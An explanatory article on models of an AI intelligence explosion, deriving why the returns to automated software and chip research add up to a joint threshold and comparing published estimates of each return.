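# Whether hardware and software feedback loops jointly exceed the explosion threshold

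## The two feedback loops and the threshold for each

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) depends on better software and better computer chips. Human researchers have produced nearly all of both, but AI systems now do a growing part of the work. If they come to do all of it, each kind of progress will feed back on itself. Better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the chips it has, and better chips let it run more of them for the same money. Economists and forecasters disagree about whether either loop would keep speeding up without human labour. They have also asked whether two loops that are each too weak to accelerate alone could accelerate together.

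In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. He reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

A feedback loop alone does not guarantee that progress will keep accelerating. Suppose each new machine is 10% better at design work than its predecessor, but the next 10% improvement takes 20% more design work to find. Each generation then takes longer to arrive than the one before. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes this possibility as an initial speed-up when automation happens, followed by a slowdown.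 Progress keeps accelerating only if the machines' ability to find improvements grows faster than the difficulty of finding them.

### What each loop contains

The software loop covers everything that improves an AI system without changing its chips: training algorithms, data, and the refinements developers add after the main training run. Its central example is the full automation of research and engineering at the leading AI companies.

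In the hardware loop, which Forethought calls the chip technology loop, AI would take over research at companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print their circuits. The same number of factories would then produce chips that perform more computation for the same price. Forethought expects this research to be automated later than software research, partly because semiconductor experiments are physical and partly because much of the know-how passes from master to apprentice inside a few firms.

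The chip production loop is separate from the software and hardware loops. AI and robots mine the materials and build and run the factories, so the number of chips grows whether or not their quality improves. Unlike the other two loops, it needs advanced robotics.

Better chips and better software both raise effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. AI labour, the research work that AI systems supply, is likewise the computation available for running AI researchers multiplied by the quality of their software. If a company's chips can run the equivalent of 10,000 human researchers, software that needs half as much computation per researcher raises the number to 20,000. Chips twice as fast would have the same effect, and the two improvements together would raise it to 40,000.

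In a 2026 essay on the mathematics of self-improving AI, the philosopher Toby Ord observes that a model built on efficiency describes an explosion of labour, with ever more researchers of the same ability, and so is not strictly a model of an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. The simplification is practical because efficiency is measurable and there is no agreed way to measure intelligence.

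### The law of research progress

The standard equation comes from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones, who was trying to explain why economies had *not* exploded. In the growth models of the early 1990s, the rate of technological progress was proportional to the number of researchers. A growing population would then mean ever faster growth in income per head, and, as Jones (1998), in *Growth*, recounts, the record of the twentieth century contradicts that prediction. His remedy was to let the productivity of research depend on how much researchers had already discovered. Economists first applied the resulting law to the productivity of whole economies. According to Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, they have since used it for single technologies too, computing hardware among them. In their notation, with E for research effort, it reads:

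growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

A is the level of the technology, such as the efficiency of AI software, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

Beta (β) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling the level of technology halves the growth rate that a given research team can achieve, and if β is 2, it cuts that rate to a quarter. Economists call this effect "fishing out" because researchers catch the easy ideas first.

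Lambda (λ) describes how crowding among people or AI systems working at the same time affects the pace of research. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) explains how this differs from ordinary production. Doubling labour, machines and land can always double the output of goods, because the same process can be repeated, but a second copy of the same discovery is worth almost nothing.

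The ratio λ/β, written r, is the returns to research. It is the number of times a technology doubles when the cumulative research put into it doubles. Erdil and colleagues also give an equivalent definition. When research effort and technology both grow exponentially, r is the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of the effort. If research effort in a field doubles every four years and its technology doubles every two, r is 2. Historical data can therefore provide some evidence about r before any automation has taken place, although Erdil and colleagues warn that good data on both effort and output are scarce.

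In the economy Jones had in mind, the researchers are human and their number grows with the population. Technology then settles into growth at a constant rate, equal to r times the growth rate of the research workforce. Ideas get harder to find, but the growing number of researchers makes up for it, so exponential progress cannot continue if the workforce stops growing. In such an economy, r = 1 is not a special threshold, because better technology does not itself produce more researchers.

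### One loop, fully automated

Automation changes exactly that. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a 2024 article from a research institute that tracks trends in AI, works through the simplest case. AI does all the research on AI software, and the stock of computing power, c, stays constant. Research effort is then AI labour, c × A, and the law becomes:

growth rate of A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β)

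Only the technology itself now changes on the right-hand side. As software improves, the growth rate rises if λ is larger than β (r > 1) and falls if λ is smaller (r < 1). The explosion threshold for a single loop is r = 1, where the exponent is zero and growth stays exponential.

If r = 0.8, each doubling of the cumulative work of AI researchers yields 0.8 of a doubling in software, an improvement of about 74%. The software, and with it the number of AI researchers, has then grown proportionally less than the cumulative research. With r = 1.2, the same doubling of research makes software about 2.3 times as good, so the workforce has more than doubled.

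The effect on timing is easiest to see with invented figures. Let λ be 1, so that crowding plays no part, and let the first doubling of software after full automation take six months. At the end of it there are twice as many AI researchers. With r = 0.8, however, the second doubling takes 2.4 times as much research as the first, and twice the workforce needs about seven months to do it. With r = 1.2 the second doubling takes only 1.8 times as much research, which the same workforce finishes in a little over five months. The gap widens from there:

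| Returns to research (r) | Research needed for each doubling, relative to the one before | Length of the fifth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.4 times | 12 months | 12.3 years |
| 1.0 | 2 times | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 3.8 months | 3.1 years |

A feedback loop below the threshold still produces improvement. With r = 0.8, software in the model becomes a thousand times as efficient in a little over twelve years and keeps improving forever, at a declining rate. Falling short of the threshold therefore rules out sustained acceleration, but not large or rapid change.

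When growth accelerates, r alone doesn't determine its speed either. With r = 1.2, growth is hyperbolic: the doubling times shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total, and the model reaches infinity after about 4.6 years. If λ were 0.5 and β fell in proportion, r would still be 1.2 and the loop would still explode, but after about 8.9 years. Epoch AI notes that the constant θ also changes the pace of growth without changing its kind.

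The infinity is a property of the equation, and Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects the real quantity to reach it. Something the model omits will take over first, much as overcrowding ends exponential growth in a population. The claim to test is that a hyperbola fits some substantial stretch of the path better than an exponential does. Ord also shows that growth can accelerate without reaching infinity at any finite date. If each AI researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the total number of researchers, growth would outrun every exponential but remain finite at all times. In Jones's law, growth that is faster than exponential always reaches infinity at a finite date, because every term is a power of some quantity.

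Human population growth is one rough historical example of a loop above the threshold. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) notes that the population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion. More people meant more farmers and more people thinking of better ways to farm. Forethought adds that as a technology nears its physical limits, each doubling requires more research than the last and r drops below 1, so the period of accelerating growth is only the lower part of an S-curve.

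The hardware loop has a threshold of the same form. Suppose software and spending on chips stay constant, and AI does all the chip research. If new chips compute twice as much per dollar, the company can run twice as many AI researchers once it has replaced its old stock, and those researchers work on the next generation of chips. Chip quality takes the place of A in the equation, and the loop accelerates if the returns to hardware research, r_H, exceed 1. The corresponding number for software is r_S. The two can differ a good deal, because the difficulty of finding better training algorithms doesn't determine the difficulty of printing smaller circuits.

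The derivation assumes that AI does all of the research and that doubling the number of AI researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are, which Trammell finds implausible. It also assumes that thinking is the only input. Epoch AI cautions that software research probably depends on experiments as well, and that the simple model overstates the case for an explosion if better software does little to reduce the computation those experiments need.

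### From one loop to two

Early work on AI takeoff considered hardware as well as software. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson's post about a draft report he wrote for the funder Open Philanthropy, applied growth models of Jones's type to both and let AI gradually automate the research in each. The narrower case, an explosion on a constant stock of chips, is called a "software singularity", a term Epoch AI attributes to Davidson. It has since drawn much of the attention, understandably, because software research needs no new factories and would probably be automated first.

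Epoch AI concluded that its estimates were consistent with a software singularity but were not strong evidence for one, and that the conditions for one are "considerably stronger" than those for hyperbolic growth from software and hardware combined. It was cautious partly because software and hardware have improved at similarly rapid rates, which may mean that software advances have depended on better hardware. Such dependence would count against an explosion on a constant stock of chips, but much less against one in which the chips are improving too.

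The remark doesn't specify how much weaker the joint condition is. Forethought adds the r values of the loops involved and says progress accelerates if the total exceeds 1. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a general condition for research sectors that raise one another's productivity.

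## Why the returns of the two loops add up

When better software or better chips let a company run more AI researchers, it can assign the extra ones to either software or chip research. A better training algorithm or a better chip therefore speeds up research in both fields, even if no idea from one field is ever directly useful in the other.

Forethought cited a December 2024 talk by the economist Thomas Houlden for the rule that the returns add. His work with Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek supplies the mathematics.

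### The growth rate of a shared workforce

The derivation begins with the size of the AI workforce. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, define AI labour as software quality times the number of chips times the computation each chip performs. The total computation depends on how much the company spends and how much computation a dollar buys, so the definition can also take this form:

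AI labour = software quality × computation per dollar × spending on chips

When quantities multiply, their growth rates add. (The addition is exact for continuously compounded rates, which all the growth figures below are.) With "chip quality" standing for computation per dollar:

growth of AI labour = growth of software quality + growth of chip quality + growth of spending

A real company also owns chips it bought in earlier years, but Davidson and colleagues assume for simplicity that chips wear out completely in each period. This doesn't change the steady growth rate, because a stock of chips eventually grows as fast as purchases of new chips.

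Under Jones's law, a technology settles into growth at r times the growth rate of its research workforce. Suppose AI does all the research in both fields, and each field receives a constant share of the AI labour. Both research teams then grow at the same rate as AI labour as a whole. Call that rate g:

growth of software quality = r_S × g

growth of chip quality = r_H × g

Putting these into the equation for AI labour, with n for the growth of spending, gives

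g = n + r_S × g + r_H × g

and therefore

g = n / (1 − r_S − r_H)

The two returns add because each expresses its loop's contribution to growth as a fraction of the same g, the growth rate of AI labour. As their sum approaches 1, the steady growth rate rises without limit. Once the sum reaches 1 and spending is still growing, no steady rate satisfies the equation, because AI research would already contribute at least g and the growth of spending would push the total above g.

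The returns can be added without double counting, even though an AI researcher cannot work on chips and software at the same time. If a company gives 90% of its AI labour to software and 10% to chips, doubling the total still doubles both teams. The split changes how fast each field advances at the start, as the constant θ does in Jones's law, but does not change the threshold.

### Two worked examples

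Suppose spending on chips rises by 10% a year, with r_S = 0.5 and r_H = 0.3. If AI automates only software research and chip quality stays constant, AI labour grows at 10% / (1 − 0.5), or 20% a year. If AI automates only chip research and software stays constant, AI labour grows at 10% / (1 − 0.3), or about 14% a year. If AI automates both, the two returns add up and AI labour grows at 10% / (1 − (0.5 + 0.3)), or 50% a year.

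The two loops together produce much more growth than the sum of their separate effects would suggest. The software loop alone adds ten percentage points to the growth that spending provides, and the hardware loop alone adds about four, for a total of 24%. The other 26 points of growth come from improvements in one field that lead to improvements in the other.

The 10% growth in spending raises AI labour by 10%. The larger workforce adds 5 percentage points to software growth and 3 to growth in chip quality, so AI labour grows by another 8 points. Those 8 points lead to a further 6.4. Of the 6.4, 2.5 come from software gains that led to more software gains, and 0.9 from chip gains that led to more chip gains. The other 3.0 come from gains in one field that led to gains in the other. Later rounds add 5.1, 4.1 and so on, each 80% of the one before, and the total, including the initial 10, is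 50 points.

The factor 1 / (1 − r_S − r_H) is a growth multiplier. It is 5 in this example, so each extra percentage point of spending growth adds five percentage points to the growth of AI labour. The multiplier is 10 when the returns sum to 0.9 and 20 when they sum to 0.95, so a small error in either return changes the forecast a lot near the threshold. Raising r_H from 0.3 to 0.4 in the example doubles the growth rate from 50% to 100%. For the same reason, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, calls the growth effects of automation "highly convex", since most of the increase in growth comes just before the threshold.

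Now suppose r_S is 0.6 and r_H is 0.7. The software loop alone gives steady growth of 25% a year, and the hardware loop alone gives about 33%. With both running, the first four rounds add 10, 13, 16.9 and 22 points. Each round is 30% larger than the last, so the total has no limit. The formula gives minus 33% for the two loops together, which shows that no steady rate exists and should not be read as a forecast.

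The explosion does not require growing spending. With constant spending, a pair of loops accelerates if their returns sum to more than 1 and keeps improving at a declining rate if the returns sum to less than 1, as a single loop would. If crowding affects both fields equally, the pair ends up behaving exactly like a single loop whose r is the sum of their returns.

The table compares the loops assuming constant spending, no crowding (λ = 1) and immediate replacement of old chips by new ones. It also assumes that the first doubling of AI labour takes six months in every row. This favours the single loops, because two loops running together would start faster.

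| Loops running | Returns to research | Length of the fifth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | 0.6 | 38 months | 86 years |
| Hardware only | 0.7 | 20 months | 27 years |
| Both | 1.3 | 3.2 months | 2.7 years |

### Any number of research fields

Davidson and colleagues state their condition for any number of connected technologies in terms of a matrix with one row and one column for each technology. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result: progress accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue is greater than 1. When the matrix of spillovers has no negative entries, this eigenvalue is also called the spectral radius.

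Economists can fill in the matrix in several ways that agree about where the threshold lies. The simplest is to ask how much each technology eventually improves, directly through the larger workforce, when another technology becomes 1% better. For returns of 0.6 and 0.7 the entries are:

| | Effect of 1% better software | Effect of 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| On software | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| On chips | 0.7% | 0.7% |

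The columns are identical because AI labour grows by 1% in either case, and the additional AI researchers do the same work whichever improvement made it possible to run them.

Suppose software becomes 1% better. One round later, the larger AI workforce has improved software by 0.6% and chips by 0.7%, which raises AI labour by 1.3%. In the next round, software gains 0.78% and chips gain 0.91%, so AI labour rises by 1.69%. Each round's percentage gain in AI labour is 1.3 times the previous one. That factor is the spectral radius, and in a table of this kind it always equals r_S + r_H.

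In a more complicated network, the factor may vary for the first few rounds while the mix of improvements shifts among the fields. The spectral radius is the value it then settles at. *Economic Networks* (2022), a text on the mathematics of linked industries, applies the same quantity to shocks in demand. When customers buy more cars, carmakers buy more steel and steelmakers buy more coal. If the spectral radius of the production network is below 1, the effect fades at that rate as it passes from supplier to supplier.

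In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) reaches a parallel result for organisations. Burtsev defines a reproduction number for AI research as the extra research productivity from a small gain in capability, divided by the rate at which further gains become harder. In epidemiology, an infection spreads if its reproduction number is above 1, meaning that each case causes more than one other. Similarly, a laboratory with a reproduction number below 1 cannot sustain self-improvement alone. But if laboratories learn from one another's advances, the group can be above the threshold while every member is below it, much as an infection can persist by moving between towns even if it would die out in any one of them alone.

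Burtsev's result agrees with that of Davidson and colleagues, but this agreement supports only the mathematics. Both results rest on the same property of matrices, and neither shows that actual laboratories or research fields are so strongly connected.

### Weighting the returns

Software and chips influence each other here only through the size of the AI workforce. For any set of technologies connected in that way, the matrix condition reduces to a sum with one term per technology. Growth is explosive if the total of

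r × f × σ

exceeds 1. The automation share, f, is the fraction of research tasks in the field that AI performs; it equals 1 throughout the examples above, and anything less shrinks the term in proportion. Sigma (σ) measures how strongly the technology raises AI labour. If a 1% improvement yields 1% more AI labour, σ is 1.

The plain sum rule, r_S + r_H > 1, applies when f and σ are both 1 for software and for chips. Davidson and colleagues' 2025 slides have the same structure, with weights of 1 on software and chips, but add terms for an economy in which AI also raises output, which pays for more chips.

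σ could be larger than 1, because a company with better chips can train a more capable model as well as run more copies of its present one, and each copy of the more capable model does more research. Forethought conservatively estimates that the second effect is as large as the first, so that one doubling of chip quality amounts to two doublings of AI labour. In the example with r_S = 0.5 and r_H = 0.3, a σ of 2 for chips would raise the sum from 0.8 to 1.1, above the threshold.

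This makes it easy to count the same effect twice. Forethought includes capability gains in r by measuring every software improvement as the efficiency gain that would be equally useful for research. Its r therefore already contains σ, and multiplying by σ again would overstate the case for an explosion. Two published values of r may not be comparable, or safe to add, until both refer to doublings of AI labour.

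### The round trip between software and chips

Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for two fields that looks quite different from a sum. They assume that neither field can sustain an acceleration by itself, and work out how far each falls short. The pair accelerates if the product of the two shortfalls is smaller than the product of the effects around the loop that joins the fields. Their two fields are training efficiency and inference efficiency, meaning the computation needed to train a model and to run it afterwards, and they leave hardware for future work. The algebra carries over to chips without difficulty. For software and chips that share an AI workforce, the condition becomes

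r_S / (1 − r_S) × r_H / (1 − r_H) > 1

The fraction r_S / (1 − r_S) is the percentage by which software has improved once the software loop has run its course, if chips become 1% better for some outside reason. The better chips raise AI labour by 1%, which improves software by r_S per cent. The better software raises AI labour again, which improves software further, and so on. With r_S = 0.6, the total improvement in software is 1.5%.

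The other fraction gives the effect of software on chips. With r_H = 0.7, every 1% improvement in software eventually makes chips about 2.3% better. A 1% improvement in chips therefore leads, through better software, to a further 3.5% improvement in chips, and each round of improvement is larger than the last. With returns of 0.5 and 0.3, the further improvement is only 0.43%, and the process dies out.

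The product condition and the sum rule are the same condition. When both returns are below 1, both sides can be multiplied by (1 − r_S) × (1 − r_H) without reversing the inequality:

r_S × r_H > (1 − r_S) × (1 − r_H)

r_S × r_H > 1 − r_S − r_H + r_S × r_H

r_S + r_H > 1

The product r_S × r_H appears on both sides and cancels. The product condition is not valid if either return is above 1. With r_S = 1.2 and r_H = 0.5, for instance, it comes to minus 6, which seems to rule out an explosion even though the software loop would produce one on its own. The sum rule remains valid when a return is above 1.

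### What the sum rule needs from the AI workforce

Adding the returns assumes that the workforce benefits fully from both technologies in both fields. Suppose instead that better software helped only chip research and better chips helped only software research. A 1% improvement in chips would then make software 0.6% better, which would make chips another 0.42% better. The next round would improve chips by 0.18%.

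Under these conditions, the pair explodes only if r_S × r_H exceeds 1. The product of two returns below 1 is also below 1, so two technologies that are each below the threshold could not exceed it together. With r_S at 0.6, chips would need returns of at least 1.67.

The difference follows from Cunningham and colleagues' general rule that the strengths of links multiply along a path and add across separate paths. In the imaginary case, a software improvement can affect later software by only one path, through chips. A shared workforce adds many more paths, because the improvement can also act on software directly, act on software several times before it passes to chips, or go back and forth between the two. Each path may be weak, but there are enough of them to bring the total above 1.

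The real situation probably lies between the two extremes. AI systems that improve algorithms may not be as good at semiconductor research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. They consider an acceleration in narrow capabilities more likely in the near term. They apply the distinction to economic output, but if chip research also depends on broad capabilities, some software progress would add to the workforce in algorithm research and do little for chip research.

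Suppose that only a fraction k of a software improvement's effect reaches chip research, while better chips still help both fields fully. The return on the round trip is then multiplied by k. With returns of 0.6 and 0.7, the round-trip return was 3.5, so the pair still explodes if k is greater than 0.29. With returns of 0.5 and 0.6, which add up to 1.1, the round-trip return is only 1.5, so k must exceed 0.67. A pair that passes the sum rule comfortably can therefore still explode when skill transfers poorly, but one that barely passes needs a nearly complete transfer.

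The two loops share an AI workforce in practice only if AI companies sell chip firms such as Nvidia and TSMC access to their best systems, or do chip research themselves. In Burtsev's model, the transfer of improvements between organisations is a quantity to be measured separately from the strength of the loop inside each one. An AI company that kept its strongest models to itself would weaken the connection between the loops, even if those models were excellent at designing chips.

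The connections can also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their performance roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, much sooner than the returns to spending on human labour did. The economists take this as evidence that extra computation for running AI researchers soon loses its effect on training research. Their curve for the agents comes from a single run on one narrow task, so it is weak evidence about chips. But it illustrates why they call the explosion condition local, meaning that it applies to whether progress is accelerating with the connections as they are now. If one of the connections later fell to zero, the fields would no longer reinforce each other, and one could accelerate without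 the other.

### Four possible cases

There are four possibilities, depending on how each return and their sum compare with 1. The table gives an example of each, assuming complete automation, a fully shared workforce and spending that grows by 10% a year. The percentages are steady growth rates of AI labour.

| Returns to research | Software loop alone | Hardware loop alone | Both loops |
|---|---|---|---|
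| r_S = 1.2, r_H = 0.5 | Accelerates | 20% | Accelerates |
| r_S = 0.6, r_H = 1.5 | 25% | Accelerates | Accelerates |
| r_S = 0.6, r_H = 0.7 | 25% | 33% | Accelerates |
| r_S = 0.5, r_H = 0.3 | 20% | 14% | 50% |

If the software loop exceeds the threshold on its own, an explosion can begin on existing chips, and the hardware loop affects only its speed. With constant spending, no crowding and a first doubling of six months, adding a hardware loop with r_H = 0.5 raises the sum of the returns from 1.2 to 1.7. This shortens the time to infinity in the model from 4.6 years to about two, although delays in making and installing chips would make the speedup smaller.

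If only the hardware loop exceeds the threshold on its own, automating software research gives a temporary boost, and sustained acceleration doesn't start until AI takes over chip research. The software loop still raises the sum of the returns from 1.5 to 2.1 at that point, but an analyst who examined each loop separately would already have predicted the explosion from the hardware loop.

The sum rule changes the answer only when neither loop exceeds the threshold alone but the two exceed it together. Forethought describes this possibility qualitatively, saying that software may be too weak to drive an explosion alone, but that software and chip technology may still drive one together. Software progress would speed up when AI took over software research and then slow down, as a loop below the threshold should. Once AI had taken over chip research too, better chips would enlarge the AI workforce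 in both fields. Forethought expects that progress in chips would make new software improvements possible even if the software loop had already slowed. A slowdown in software progress after the full automation of software research would therefore not rule out a joint explosion.

If the sum is below 1, the two loops cannot sustain an acceleration, though a third source of growth, such as robots that build chip factories, might still raise the total above 1. Without a third source, the growth rate of AI labour settles at a multiple of the growth rate of spending. This multiple can be large. With returns of 0.5 and 0.3, the AI workforce doubles about every 17 months when spending doubles every seven years.

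## Published estimates of each return and of their sum

The values of r_S and r_H determine which of the four cases applies. Researchers have estimated both from the history of human research. Most central estimates are between 0.8 and 2 for AI software, a range that includes the threshold, and between 4 and 7 for chips. If the chip figures are even roughly right, fully automating chip research would produce an explosion without any software improvement, and the sum of the returns would affect only the explosion's speed.

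Analysts disagree about how to measure the growth of a technology and of the research behind it, and the choice of measure can change the estimated return fivefold.

### Software

The most detailed data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers estimate how much each update raises its playing strength. Epoch AI converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have strengthened the older version equally. It measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. The resulting r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. A bell curve with that centre and width has about 13% of its area above 1, so the chess data are evidence against an explosion but don't rule one out. Each test also uses computation, so r measures the returns to thinking and experimenting together.

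For four other fields, Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement over several years. It measured effort by the number of authors who published relevant work, began with a wide range of possible values for r, and narrowed the range with that one data point. A single point can't reveal whether Jones's law fits the field at all. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives the central values:

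- 1.4 for computer vision, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4
- 1.6 for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error
- 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems
- 1.1 for linear programming, a standard method of optimisation

Epoch AI puts more weight on Stockfish than on these fields because the Stockfish data are better. All five values are high compared with those for research in general. For the whole US economy, Epoch AI cites an earlier estimate of 0.32 and gets 0.25 when it repeats the analysis.

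In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used counts of published papers to estimate r for language models and for vision. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists their central values as 1.26 for vision and 1.89 for language models, before any correction for scarce experiment compute. The range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above the threshold. But language-model researchers borrow heavily from other branches of AI, and counts of language papers omit that work.

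Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, starts from Epoch AI's figure for vision and tries to convert it into a return measured in AI labour, with the number of chips held constant.

| Adjustment | Change | r_S afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in computer vision | – | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also yields more capable models | × 2 | 2.8 |
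| Developers improve models after the main training run | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Computation for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers have no new scales of hardware to explore | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Easy improvements run out by about 2030 | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The factor of 9/16 is the ratio of two measured doubling times for training efficiency in computer vision. Epoch AI found a doubling time of 9 months. OpenAI found 16 months when it held the level of performance fixed, which excludes algorithms that help only on larger machines.

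The doubling for capability matters most, because without it the final r_S would be 0.6. Davidson and Houlden chose the factor of 2 as a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggested about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested about 2.5. Using 1.7 throughout would give a final r_S of 1.0, and 2.5 would give 1.5. Their median is therefore above the threshold only because of a conversion between better AI researchers and more AI researchers that nobody has measured directly. Their range for r_S is 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three either side of the median, and they put the chance that software progress initially accelerates at about 60%.

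Forethought reports a narrower range of 0.5 to 2 from Eth and Davidson's review of the evidence, after adjusting for scarce experiment compute. Tadepalli gives the same review's range as 1 to 4, which comes from dividing the growth in efficiency in each field by the growth in research.

Tadepalli's own estimate, from October 2026, concerns the computation needed to run AI systems more than the computation needed to train them. Half its weight goes to the rate of decline in the computation needed to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. Other researchers inferred this rate from the prices of openly released models. The other half goes to three estimates of training efficiency. Together they give efficiency growth of 92% a year, continuously compounded. The number of staff at the leading AI companies has grown by 86% a year on the same basis, so the estimate of r_S is 1.07,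 with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

That result depends heavily on who counts as a researcher. Tadepalli also reports that research and engineering staff across the sector grows by only about 23% a year. Dividing by this slower growth would raise r_S to about 4.4. Counting experiment compute as a research input would instead lower it to 0.8. Neither headcount is clearly right. The leading companies use outside ideas, so their headcount omits some of the research effort, but much of the sector's staff does nothing to advance the best models.

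The rate of efficiency growth is just as uncertain. One of Tadepalli's four sources attributes nearly all of the progress from 2012 to 2023 to changes whose benefits grow with the scale of training. Only a 2.6-fold gain over the whole period was independent of scale. If only that gain counted, r_S would be about 0.1.

### Hardware

The main source for chips is the *Takeoff speeds report* of 2023, the long report behind Davidson's post on takeoff. Davidson measured effort by the semiconductor industry's inflation-adjusted spending on research and development, and output by computation per dollar. From 1970 to 2018, cumulative research spending grew by 7.9% a year and computation per dollar by 53%, which gives an r_H of 6.7.

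The returns have fallen over time. Davidson obtains 7.1 for 1970 to 2008 and 4.3 for the following decade. For graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, he obtains 5.2 for 2006 to 2022 and adopts that as his central estimate. At that rate, doubling cumulative research makes chips about 37 times as cost-effective. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, gives a value of about 5 for chips. It measures output by the number of transistors on a chip, so its agreement with Davidson's estimate does not depend on how computation is priced, but both estimates use research spending data from Bloom and colleagues.

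Davidson describes the numbers in this part of his report as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". The figures for all chips rest on computation per dollar in only three years (1970, 2008 and 2018). He attributes all of the improvement in computation per dollar to research, but some of it probably came from larger factories and manufacturing experience, which AI researchers wouldn't reproduce by thinking alone. If research accounted for only half, the GPU figure would fall from 5.2 to 2.6.

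The estimate of r_H also depends on whose research is counted. The GPU estimate compares progress in one kind of chip with the slow-growing research spending of the whole semiconductor industry. Davidson reports that Nvidia's research spending grew by 14% a year from 2005 to 2021. GPUs improved by 28% a year over nearly the same period, so dividing by the growth in Nvidia's spending gives an r_H of 2. That is probably too low, because it leaves out manufacturers such as TSMC, whose research spending grew by only 4% to 5% a year. But Tadepalli's software estimate uses the fast-growing staff of leading companies, so it can't be fairly compared with an r_H based on the whole industry.

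Forethought adjusts Davidson's figure to apply to an explosion, starting from a rounded value of 5 that covers all the inputs to chip research. AI labour replaces only the thinking and doesn't multiply the laboratories and equipment. Assuming that thinking makes up 60% of the inputs, Forethought lowers r_H to 3. It then doubles r_H to 6 because better chips also make it possible to train more capable models. Returns have been falling, which brings r_H down to perhaps 4. Finally, Forethought lowers r_H again because some experts think present chip technology is approaching fundamental limits. It gives no number for this step, but expects r_H to remain "comfortably above 1".

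### The estimates side by side

The ranges below are of different kinds, and some sources give only a central value. Where the output is "AI labour", the estimate includes gains in the capability of AI researchers as well as their number.

| Source | Published | Data and method | Research input | Output | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Software** | | | | | |
| Epoch AI, Stockfish | 2024 | Record of individual updates | Tests of proposed changes | Running efficiency | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |
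| Epoch AI, vision | 2024 | One average growth rate | Publishing authors | Training efficiency | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) |
| Epoch AI, reinforcement learning | 2024 | One average growth rate | Publishing authors | Data needed for learning | 1.6 |
| Epoch AI, logic solvers | 2024 | One average growth rate | Publishing authors | Running efficiency | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI, linear programming | 2024 | One average growth rate | Publishing authors | Running efficiency | 1.1 |
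| Ho and Whitfill, vision | 2025 | One average growth rate | Published papers | Training efficiency | 1.26 (0.73–2.09) |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 2025 | One average growth rate | Published papers | Training efficiency | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) |
| Eth and Davidson | 2025 | Review of several fields | Researchers | AI labour | 0.5–2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | 2025 | Vision estimate with adjustments | Researchers | AI labour | 1.2 (0.4–3.6) |
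| Tadepalli | 2026 | Ratio of recent growth rates | Staff of leading AI companies | Mainly running efficiency | 1.07 (0.45–2.52) |
| **Hardware** | | | | | |
| Bloom and colleagues | 2020 | Ratio of long-run growth rates | Research spending divided by wages | Transistors per chip | about 5 |
| *Takeoff speeds report*, all chips | 2023 | 1970–2018 | Research spending after inflation | Computation per dollar | 6.7 |
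| *Takeoff speeds report*, all chips | 2023 | 2008–2018 | Research spending after inflation | Computation per dollar | 4.3 |
| *Takeoff speeds report*, GPUs | 2023 | 2006–2022 | Research spending after inflation | Computation per dollar | 5.2 |
| Forethought | 2025 | Davidson's estimate with adjustments | Thinking only | AI labour | about 4, before a discount for limits |

### Adding figures in different units

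Few of the published pairs measure both returns in doublings of AI labour, as the sum rule requires.

Software estimates mostly count people or papers, while Davidson's hardware estimates count dollars. Salaries tend to rise faster than prices, so the same number of engineers costs more each year, even after adjusting for inflation. Spending therefore grows faster than the workforce, so an r_H based on dollars is too low to compare with an r_S based on people. If the real cost of an engineer rose by 1% a year, the GPU estimate would increase from 5.2 to about 6.4. Spending also covers equipment, which Forethought accounts for with its reduction to 60%.

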